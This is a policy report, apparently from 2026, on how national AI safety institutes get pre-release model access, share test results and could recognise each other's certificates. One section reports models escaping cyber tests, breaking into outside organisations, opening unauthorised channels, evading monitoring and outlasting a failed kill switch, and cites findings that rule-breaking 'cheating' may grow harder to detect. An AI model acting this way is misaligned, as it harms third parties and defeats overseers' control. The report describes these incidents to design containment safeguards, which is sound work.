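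The companies would still judge the evidence and decide how to respond, however. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary committee how they would respond to a warning from the institute or from British intelligence. OpenAI's representative said that it would look into the warning at once and could pause training or cancel a release. Anthropic's said that it would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing. Both said that they could not always switch off a model that another firm was hosting.

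Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents, and if these do not settle whether the company has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the Act allows it to request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis and reasons and set a deadline.

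A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Under the next article, the Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it if it doesn't.

These powers are strong over a product on sale in Europe but weaker for the kind of access that British testers had to GPT-6.2 Astra. The Act's duties attach to models that a company places on the EU market, so a demand to see a model months before launch would have a less certain legal basis, and a company can avoid the question by not offering the model in Europe. Article 92 does not mention versions with reduced safeguards, and a company could argue that it has to give the Office access only to the model it sells. Compulsion may also get the Office a login and documents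 but no engineer willing to explain them. The Office would therefore do well to maintain voluntary relations with developers alongside its powers.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to move towards the European position. Their report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, and listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release.

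The separation answers an objection in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that regulatory powers would threaten the safety institute's standing as a trusted technical body. A developer that shows its unfinished model to a friendly expert may be more guarded with an official who can fine it. With two bodies, the developer would still wonder what the expert tells the regulator, so a British law would have to specify which findings they can share.

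### The American request of September 2026

In CEPA's August article, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, called its partnership with the US government "very robust". There had already been a warning sign in June, when Washington put temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that it offered only to approved partners. The British institute did not receive it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests, and cited a Financial Times report that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the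 week before, ahead of that model's public release.

Later that month, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to MPs that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked a jump in capability across the industry.

Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new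 AI models*, dated the models' launch to 22 September and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

A senior American official explained to Politico that the White House wanted to review each model and secure US systems before partners saw it, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier seems inconsistent with that policy, unless the Americans had already finished with that model. As described, the request was for a delay, not a ban. But a delay can have the same effect for a tester, because if the American review ends on launch day, the British have no time before launch to find a flaw and the developer has none to fix it.

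The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety. His government did not protest publicly, and said in a statement that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision on Britain's testing of AI models. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions from Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him on several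 weeks of talks with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to models before release.

The word "retain" was carefully chosen. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The 17-day interruption is therefore best read as the approximate time between press reports of the request and Narayan's announcement. The institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and it is unclear whether it ever regained it. The only model Narayan named came from Google, which the reported request did not mention, so the December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence than the announcement that OpenAI had resumed cooperation.

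#### What another state's permission is worth

Anthropic, at least, seems to have complied with Washington's request without a legal order. It had faced export restrictions in June, which gave it good reason to comply. Britain's agreements were with the companies, so it had no agreed way to object to a request from the US government and no deadline for the American review.

Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law on access would help if a company refused for its own reasons, but much less if it refused because the White House had asked it to. The MPs who want such a law admit that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering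 Mythos 5.1 there.

A written agreement between the two governments might achieve more. It could give American agencies a fixed period, say ten working days, to examine a model before the developer shares it with named partners. If the official's explanation was sincere, Washington would lose little by agreeing to this. The fixed period would also let a certifier plan, which nobody could do in September.

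A second interruption would also affect other countries. On 30 November Burnham said that he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain can share its staff and methods with them, but not models that it can access only with permission.

### Which results can go to whom

An institute that has tested a model holds several kinds of information that carry very different risks. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories with the International Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. It is hard to know where to start when a case is unclear.

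The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, dated 8 July 2026, takes openness as the default. Evaluators should always state the purpose of a test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access would need to declare that as a conflict.

The paper makes three exceptions: dangerous test material, methods of attack, and test questions that future models might learn from. Even in these cases, it recommends describing how the evaluators built and checked a dataset, perhaps with harmless examples. It also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments and Network members can get more under controls, and the developer may need every detail of a flaw to fix it.

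The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts the results of biological tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Some results are for the public, some are for trusted expert networks, and some stay private. Information can be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will cause no harm. This seems right for a recipe or a laboratory protocol, but as a general rule it would let developers keep an unflattering score private because nobody had yet shown that releasing it was harmless.

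#### How publication spoils a test

Developers train language models on text from the internet. If an institute publishes its test questions and answers, later models may learn them and score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination. Evaluators sometimes add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the questions out and lets others check whether a model has seen them. However, copies without the string still spread.

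The Canadian institute's remedy is to keep some questions private. Suppose an institute writes 200 questions, publishes 150 chosen at random and keeps the other 50 private. A year later, a new model gets 90% of the published questions right and 60% of the private ones. The gap is 30 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14, so the model has almost certainly learned from the published set. If it had scored 80% on the private questions, the gap would be 10 points with a margin of 12, and the institute could not tell whether the model had learned from the published set, because 50 private questions are enough to detect only severe contamination.

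Developers can also use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The Canadian paper therefore concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk. It does not specify the exact proportion.

Keeping test questions secret complicates mutual recognition, because a foreign laboratory cannot repeat a test without the questions. Every laboratory that holds them makes a leak more likely. If each of ten institutes had a 2% chance of leaking a test in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Institutes could instead write separate sets of questions to the same specification, but showing that the sets are equally hard would take extra work.

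The questions can also leak during the test. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could record every question sent to it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect the secrets of both sides, and that current methods protect the evaluator's particularly badly. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator has little means of checking whether it complies. Running the model on hardware that neither side fully controls would give better protection, though a developer may be unwilling to let the model's weights, its most valuable file, leave its own servers.

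#### Four channels

No group of institutes is known to have adopted a full scheme for this. The table shows a possible scheme that follows the Canadian paper's reasoning and divides its trusted bodies into three channels. The bilateral column applies to two institutes with a written secrecy agreement.

| Information | Public | Whole Network | Bilateral | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, settings, error margins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
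| Scores on ordinary abilities | Yes, after release | Yes, after release | Earlier if the developer agrees | Not needed |
| Scores on dangerous abilities | Headline finding | Scores and margins | Full test report | Details tied to real targets |
| Ordinary test questions | A sample | A larger sample for joint tests | Full set, to repeat a test | Not needed |
| Dangerous test material | Description | Description, harmless examples | Selected items, for vetted staff | Full set |
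| Unrepaired flaws and working attacks | After repair, in outline | A warning that the flaw exists | Details, if the partner can help | Details that affect national security |
| Developer secrets, such as source code | No | No | Only with consent or a legal basis | Only with consent or a legal basis |

The developer should hear about an unrepaired flaw before anyone in the table does, unless it is itself under investigation.

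The Network-wide column is the hardest to fill. The Network's ten members have different secrecy laws, and some have no national security staff who could receive a sensitive report. The Five Eyes channels that Britain and Canada plan to use for such reports exclude six of the ten. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries under a suitable agreement. The British and Singaporean institutes are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether either could receive what the AI Office learns through its new powers.

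The top rows matter most for certification. A foreign certifier could do a lot with the method, settings, score and error margin, and none of these would help an attacker much. It could not check for itself whether dangerous test questions were good, so it would have to rely on someone with clearance who had read them. An institute could make this easier by inviting one vetted person from a partner country to read the questions on its premises.

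### Tests that reached the outside world

An institute that asks for a model without safeguards will be handling something that can do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a cyber test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the Anthropic breaches to a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner about the test environment, rather than to a deliberate escape.

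Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures by the end of September. Some models had opened unauthorised channels to other agents or evaded monitoring. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually.

The British institute also made a mistake, though a harmless one. It misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the simulated network and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. The models stayed within the simulation. The same kind of error in the barrier between the simulation and the internet would have been much more serious, and a model that is good at finding configuration errors is more likely to exploit one.

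A tester should therefore meet some conditions before it receives a model:

- The test network has no route to the internet. If the model runs on the developer's servers, one narrow connection carries its text in and out. An instruction to stay inside is not a barrier.
- Developer and tester agree in writing who closes which connection, and each checks the other's part. Anthropic and its partner might have avoided their misunderstanding this way.
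- People who did not build the network try to get out of it before the model arrives, and again after any change.
- Someone can cut the power or the connection without going through software that the model can reach. At a median of 42.6 hours, a run lasts through at least one night, so this person needs a night shift.
- The logs go to a place where the model cannot alter them, and somebody reads them while the test is running.
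- Only vetted staff hold the keys to the model, and access ends on a fixed date.
- The tester has a deadline for telling the developer, partner institutes and any victim about a failure.

An accreditation body could inspect most of these conditions on a visit, as it would inspect the locks in a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. Meeting them is expensive for a small institute, which might do better to send its staff to a partner's facility than to build its own.

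Even a tester that met all of them could miss a failure. The British institute has studied what it calls "cheating", in which a model goes outside the task or breaks the stated rules. According to Mondaq, its findings suggest that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve. That is a reason to design the barrier on the assumption that nobody will notice the attempt.

### Openness and secrecy

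The joint exercises provide the best argument for openness. The institutes in the pilot could explain why their maths scores differed only because they shared code and logs. Outsiders can notice that two models are swapped in a published summary only because the full results are also public. Errors in a secret test last until someone with clearance happens to find them, and that person may stay silent to avoid embarrassing a colleague.

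Publishing results also informs the people who have to defend themselves. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The institute had published the models' success rate, the cost of a run and its own router mistake. Companies need that information to judge the risk they face, and attackers learn little from it beyond the attack's low cost.

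Secrecy is well justified for details that would help an attacker. The case is fair for test questions too, since five months of work on a test network can lose much of its value in an afternoon if the details get out. Secrecy also keeps developers willing to cooperate, but this reason deserves the most suspicion. A developer that starts by protecting its source code can easily move on to protecting its reputation, and an institute that wants access to the next model has an incentive to let it.

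As a safeguard, an institute that withholds something could record its reason and when it will review the decision. An attack that the developer has since blocked may be safe to describe after six months, and test questions that every new model answers correctly no longer need to be kept secret. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay secret. A foreign partner could also see from the record that something was missing from the report, and could at least ask about it.

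## Accepting another country's test or certificate

Suppose the Canadian institute tests version 4.2 of the coding agent, sees no break-in in 299 runs and sends the British institute the full report. The British institute could do as little as read the report, or as much as tell British buyers that a Canadian certificate is as good as a British one. Relying more on the Canadian institute saves it work but also makes it more dependent on people it cannot supervise.

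### From reading to relying

| Step | What London does | What it has to trust | What it can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Decides where to aim its own tests | Very little | The findings, by testing |
| Reuse the data | Grades the Canadian logs itself, or adds them to its own | That the logs are complete and come from version 4.2 | The grading and the statistics |
| Accept the result | Runs no test, but applies its own limit | The testers' skill and honesty | Their accreditation, their record, a few repeat runs |
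| Accept the certificate | Lets the Canadian decision stand | The Canadian requirement and the certifier as well | Whether the certificate is genuine, current and covers this product |

Reusing another country's data is useful and carries little risk. If British testers complete another 300 runs without a break-in, the two countries have 599 clean runs between them, and the failure rate they can rule out falls from 1% to 0.5%. Neither has to accept the other's judgment, because each can read the other's logs. But they must agree on the tasks and settings beforehand, or nobody will know what the combined figure measures.

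Accepting a result is a bigger change, because London stops examining the evidence. It could still repeat 30 of the runs as a spot check. If the agent's true failure rate were 10%, those 30 runs would include at least one break-in 96% of the time. If it were 2%, twice the limit, they would include one only 45% of the time. A spot check can therefore expose a fake or badly botched test but cannot confirm a good one, so London also needs some reason to trust the laboratory.

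### Accreditors that inspect one another

A British importer who receives a test report from a laboratory in Sydney has probably never heard of the laboratory, so the importer relies on a chain of inspections. NATA, the Australian accreditation body, has assessed the laboratory, and assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies have assessed NATA. UKAS, the British accreditation body, therefore treats NATA's accreditation as equivalent to its own.

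Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran these arrangements: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), mainly for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which combines their work, began full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). This single arrangement will cover everything the two older ones did, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026). The new organisation's remit includes laboratories, certification bodies, inspection bodies and the organisers of proficiency tests, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). AI testing would also need organisers of proficiency tests.

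In a peer evaluation, a team from other accreditation bodies reads the accreditor's files and interviews its staff. The team also watches the accreditor assess a laboratory, to check whether its assessors notice what they should. A new team repeats the evaluation every few years. Many accreditors belong to a regional group that organises these visits, and the global organisation evaluates the group. *International recognition*, from IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, says that a regional group without international recognition cannot offer its members international acceptance.

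UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Accreditors make this promise to one another, and it doesn't oblige a government to accept anything. It covers only the tests listed in each laboratory's accreditation.

An AI testing laboratory could apply for accreditation today, because ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, isn't tied to any field and lets a laboratory use its own method if it can show that the method is fit for its purpose. For the 299-run test, the laboratory would have to show that good agents usually pass and bad ones usually fail, which is difficult without agents whose true failure rates are already known. UKAS would also need assessors who can tell careful elicitation from careless elicitation, and many people with that skill probably work for the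 institutes or the developers.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already obtain certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, assign someone to deal with them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds, and a certifier checks that it does.

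The standard sets no limit on how often an agent may break into a server. Even if version 4.2 failed the 299-run test, its developer could hold a valid certificate if it had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own procedures. The certificate covers how the organisation works, but a British buyer would mainly want to know how the agent behaves.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including what their auditors need to know about AI. An accreditor can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent, and other accreditors can then rely on that decision. This makes international recognition easier to arrange for 42001 than for other parts of AI certification.

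The certificate still has some use in a scheme for models, because an organisation that follows the standard should have risk assessments and records of its decisions, which an auditor of the coding agent would otherwise have to piece together. But it would be a mistake to recognise a Canadian 42001 certificate as proof that a model is safe. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, so a buyer who wants to read the requirements will probably have to pay for them.

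### The Common Criteria

The closest precedent for certifying models across borders comes from IT security. The Common Criteria are a shared set of rules for evaluating products such as firewalls and encrypted disks. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member governments accept certificates issued by other members.

Some Common Criteria members issue and accept certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as a "certificate consuming" participant in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria portal's *News and Events* page. Before a country may issue certificates that other members recognise, experts from those members observe some of its evaluations first-hand, and they return periodically to check. The same division between issuing and accepting members would suit AI well. Kenya, for example, belongs to the International Network and could accept test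 results without first building a laboratory to test for the most dangerous capabilities.

Evaluations have seven assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7. At EAL 2 the evaluators test the product and study its basic design. At EAL 4 they also look at the detailed design and some of the source code. The original arrangement of May 2000 covered certificates up to EAL 4.

In September 2014, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) narrowed the scope of their mutual recognition, as described in *Recognition of CC certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's information security office. Members recognise certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a jointly written document that sets the security requirements for one type of product. For other products, they recognise the evaluation only up to Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 2, plus an assessment of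 how the maker repairs flaws. A firewall certified at EAL 4 without such a profile therefore counts only as EAL 2 in other member countries. Certificates issued before the change kept their recognition.

The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* explains that the members wanted to raise the security of ordinary commercial products without making them much more expensive or delaying their sale, and that they wanted "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results". They planned to base recognition on the level that all of them could achieve through the shared profiles. Deep evaluations depend heavily on the evaluator's judgment, so two laboratories could do quite different work and award the same level. A smaller group of European governments continued to recognise higher levels among themselves.

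Audits of AI developers would probably follow the same pattern. An AAL-2 audit relies on staff interviews and the auditor's judgment about what to investigate, so a government would have good reason to accept one only from a country whose auditors it knows well. Many more governments could accept a test with fixed tasks, settings and scoring. A shared profile for coding agents would specify all of these, along with the limit and the required records.

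Work would continue after the profile is written. Members recognise an evaluation only if it was done against a profile whose supporting documents have passed a review, according to the Common Criteria portal's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*. The technical community that writes the profiles for disk encryption keeps revising its test instructions in public, and took comments on one set of changes until December 2025. A rolling exchange between AI institutes would do much the same.

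The CCRA is not legally binding, but its members honour it. The informality of the agreements between AI institutes is therefore less of an obstacle than their lack of terms for recognising each other's tests or certificates.

### Agreements between governments

Governments also sign binding agreements on conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a requirement). The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States contains two designs that could work for AI.

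In telecommunications, a body in one country checks equipment against another country's rules. NIST designates the American bodies that may do this for the European market. Neither government has to change its requirements or consider the other's adequate. Under a similar agreement on AI, a Canadian laboratory could test the coding agent against a British limit of 0.1% even if Canada's own limit were 1%. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries' rules address much the same subjects but differ in almost everything else, which makes an arrangement that works without common rules attractive.

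The United States and the European Union rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can read a European inspection report instead of sending its own staff, but it still decides whether Americans may buy the drug, and it can inspect the factory itself if it has doubts. The original 1998 agreement had little practical effect on inspections. The two sides revised it in 2017, and the FDA finished assessing the inspectorates of all EU member states for human medicines only in 2019. The arrangement took this long to work even though the regulators were experienced and factories change more slowly than AI models.

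#### The European AI Act

Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets assessment bodies from outside the Union do the work of European ones. The EU must first have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the European requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements. None of the arrangements between institutes, including the one between the EU and Singapore, is an agreement of this kind.

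The article concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain systems for identifying people by their faces. A body in Montréal could one day assess such a system for the European market. Demand for outside assessment may be modest even for high-risk systems, because the Act lets providers assess many of them themselves.

Article 39 doesn't cover general-purpose models. The duties of their providers are in a different chapter, under which the AI Office supervises providers directly and no independent body issues a certificate. A model like GPT-6 Astra therefore has no European certificate that a foreign certifier could be authorised to issue. The coding agent would come under Article 39 only if somebody used it for a high-risk purpose that requires an outside assessment.

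The Office can still use a Canadian report as evidence, and the independent evaluators that the EU's code of practice calls for could probably come from outside the Union. But without formal recognition, a developer cannot be sure in advance that the Office will accept a foreign test.

### How ready countries are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is a Beijing-based international organisation, and its project was led jointly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. Each indicator has five tiers, of which the top two, S and A, stand for "relatively stable arrangements". Four of the indicators bear on recognition:

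| Indicator, shortened | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test protocols | 14 |
| Independent verification and continued review | 10 |
| Recognition of certificates, disputes and cross-border enforcement | 7 |

The last two counts are calculated from the published percentages. The sample includes every Network member except Kenya and the EU itself, which leaves eight countries. Only seven countries in the sample reached the top tiers of the last indicator, so at least one of the eight did not. The EU's directly applicable rules count towards the results of France, Germany and Italy.

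The seven is a generous figure for recognition. The indicator combines six facts about a country:

1. Its accreditation body has signed an ILAC or IAF recognition arrangement.
2. It has signed a cooperation agreement with another country that covers AI regulation.
3. It accepts cross-border complaints about AI.
4. It has taken part in a joint investigation or similar cooperation since 2024.
5. Its courts or agencies have ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024.
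6. It reviews cross-border AI services or controls their access to its market.

Tier S requires all six facts. Tier A requires the fourth and fifth, plus either the third or the sixth. A country can therefore reach Tier A by investigating foreign companies, without recognising any foreign certificates. A country with only the accreditation arrangement and the cooperation agreement would be in Tier D, the lowest. None of the six facts concerns whether the country accepts a foreign test of an AI model.

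The index is more useful as a guide to the arrangements needed to support recognition. If a Canadian certificate turns out to be wrong, a British buyer needs somewhere to complain and an authority that can obtain the evidence from Canada. Few countries seem to have set this up. The index may have missed some that did so without publishing it, because the researchers recorded a "no" wherever they found no evidence. They warn against treating the results as a ranking.

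The World Internet Conference recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. For certificates, it suggests only exploring how different countries' audits and certification might connect. At one of the conference's seminars in July 2026, Pan Jianfeng of the Chinese security company 360 Group went further and called for a single global system of AI evaluation and mutual recognition, according to *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

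### Who would accredit the testers

The existing accreditors are the natural choice to assess private laboratories and auditors. UKAS knows how to assess a laboratory and could borrow specialists from the AI Security Institute to judge the technical work. Its decisions would then be recognised abroad through the global arrangement, once the other accreditors had agreed on how to assess this kind of testing.

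Brundage and colleagues want a dedicated programme for auditors of frontier AI, with different grades and endorsements for specialities. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American non-profit that inspects the firms auditing listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also reopen individual audits, which would catch lazy work better than occasional visits to the auditor's offices. But it would be a national body, so two countries that each had one would still have to inspect each other's.

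Accrediting the institutes themselves is harder. If the British institute lent UKAS its experts and then applied for accreditation, its own staff would do most of the assessment. Peer assessment by other institutes, on the CCRA's model, avoids this.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a more centralised system in which an International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation, and countries without its certificate could not import the most advanced AI chips. The import restriction would give governments a powerful reason to join, and a single agency could apply the same standard to every country. But the United States would have to submit its own regulation to international inspection, which is hard to imagine after the White House's conduct in 2026. Two countries can begin mutual recognition on their own, whereas Belfield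 expects that building institutions like this agency could take years or decades.

#### What a peer assessment would examine

Imagine that a British and a Japanese assessor spend a week at the Canadian institute to decide whether others should accept its tests of coding agents. They would do at least five things:

- Watch the staff set up and run part of a real evaluation.
- Take the logs of a finished test and see whether they reach the same verdict.
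- Review the institute's results in proficiency tests, and what it changed after a bad one.
- Choose an abandoned test from the records and ask why it stopped.
- Find out who could delay or change an unwelcome result before publication.

The last item matters most for a government institute. A private laboratory may want to please its client, but a government institute may face pressure from a minister who wants a national company to pass, and an accreditor has no power to remove the minister. The assessors could at least check whether the institute's director can release a result without political approval.

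The assessment should end with a list of the tests for which the other countries will accept Canadian results. The list might include tests of coding agents but leave out tests on biological weapons, because the assessors weren't allowed to see those questions.

#### Disputes and withdrawal

Suppose version 4.2 has a Canadian certificate, and a British customer then logs five break-ins in 100 tasks. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, five or more would occur about 0.3% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them.

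1. The British institute sends the logs to the Canadian laboratory and the certifier within five working days (an invented deadline). It may tell British buyers at once to stop relying on the certificate.
2. Both sides check the version and settings. Many disputes would end here, for instance because the customer had switched off a safeguard and the certificate never covered that configuration.
3. The developer gets a short period to correct factual errors, but no say over the conclusion.
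4. If the two institutes still disagree, a third repeats the test and examines the customer's tasks.
5. The members act on the cause. If the laboratory made a mistake, they suspend recognition of its agent tests until it has corrected the problem. If the developer supplied a different model for testing, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

The test method itself might also be flawed. For example, the simulated company network might lack the kind of server that the customer's agent broke into. Suspending the Canadian laboratory would not solve this problem, because every other laboratory uses the same simulation and their certificates would be in doubt too. The members would have to tell one another quickly and fix the test together.

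CCRA members try to settle disagreements by negotiation before turning to their management committee, and a member can leave by giving notice. An AI scheme would need to give its members at least as much freedom. If a panel could force Britain to keep accepting a certificate that its own experts distrusted, Britain would probably never join. But this freedom would also let a government reject a good foreign certificate to protect a company at home. Requiring the government to publish its reasons would make such a rejection more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it.

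### Objections to recognition

#### The tests are too immature

The British institute said in 2024 that the science was too young for certification, and the joint exercises exposed lenient judges and broken tasks. If one country's test is poor, it seems reckless for nine others to accept it.

The usual reply is that countries can recognise each other's tests one at a time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports that NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards listed shared testing practices among subjects that were urgent and ready for standardisation. In the same plan, methods for interpreting a model's internal workings were listed as needing more basic research. Members could start with automated tests of narrowly defined abilities, where two laboratories can show that their results agree, and leave human uplift studies until later.

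This answers the charge of recklessness, but it means starting with the tests that matter least. Recognition also has a drawback that better methods don't remove. If two institutes test independently and each has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of missing a fault, both will miss it 9% of the time. If one accepts the other's result instead of testing, the fault will be missed 30% of the time. Recognition therefore improves safety only if the institute that skips the test spends the time looking for other faults.

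#### Developers will choose the easiest certifier

A developer that can use a certificate from any of ten countries will look for the country with the lowest fees and the most lenient staff. It can also try one laboratory after another until its agent passes. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% that takes the 299-run test in five countries has about a 22% chance of passing at least once, even if none of the laboratories makes a mistake.

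A shared register of attempts would deal with the second problem. The developer would have to register each test before it began, so a certifier could see that the agent had already failed at four laboratories. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and other ways of paying for audits.

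Lax certifiers are harder to deal with. Peer assessors can detect a laboratory that skips steps, but they visit rarely, and governments dislike criticising a partner's institute. The most effective protection is probably the recipient country's right to stop accepting one laboratory's results without leaving the whole arrangement. A certifier will lose clients quickly if its certificates no longer allow them to sell in Britain.

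#### States will not give up decisions on national security

No government will let a foreign certifier decide which AI model its army may use. The events of September 2026 showed that the US government readily puts its own review of new models ahead of its partners'. A scheme that required governments to give up these decisions would fail.

Mutual recognition can leave some decisions to each country. The CCRA lets a member decline to recognise a certificate when it is choosing a product to protect classified information, and its members have accepted that exception for more than two decades. For AI, governments could accept each other's test results but decide for themselves where a system may be used. Britain, for example, would accept that version 4.2 of an agent had no break-ins in 299 runs under the agreed conditions. It could then allow a tax office to use the agent, require 2,995 runs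 without a break-in before a hospital could use it, and forbid it in the defence ministry whatever the result.

For one country to accept another's test, the report has to give the number of failures and runs and the test conditions, as well as the verdict. A country with a stricter limit could work out from "0 failures in 299 runs" how many more runs to order, which it could not do from "passed" alone.

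The reply is weaker for secret tests of biological and cyber capabilities, because a country that can't see how Canada reached its result has little reason to accept it. Those results will probably be recognized only within small groups of countries that already share intelligence. Other countries may get a warning that a model is dangerous. Such a warning is useful even without the evidence, because acting on a false one would only delay access to a useful product, while relying on a false assurance could do much more harm.

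## Keeping certificates up to date as models change

A British buyer who relies on a Canadian certificate in June also needs to know whether it still holds in September. Anthropic released five models within 111 days in 2026: Fable 5 on 9 June, then Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and, on 28 September, Sonnet 5.5. A one-year certificate based on tests of Fable 5 and issued on its release would have had more than eight months left when Sonnet 5.5 came out. By then many customers had probably moved to models that the certificate didn't cover.

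One release every four weeks is about 13 a year, and an annual audit lasting a few weeks would cover only one or two of them. The summer of 2026 may have been unusually busy, but even half that pace would be too fast for annual audits.

A certificate that names a model version at least lets a buyer see when they have moved to a later one. An outdated finding is harder to notice if the version name has stayed the same.

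### Changes behind the same name

The coding agent in the earlier examples, version 4.2, earned its certificate with 299 runs and no break-in. Any of these changes could make that finding unreliable:

| Change | Example | Who knows first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The developer lets the agent read and send email | The developer | Tasks that use email |
| Weaker safeguard | After complaints, the developer loosens a filter that stopped network scans | The developer | Tasks that the filter used to block |
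| Better elicitation | Testers find that the agent gets much further with a larger token budget | The institutes | A sample of tasks with the larger budget |
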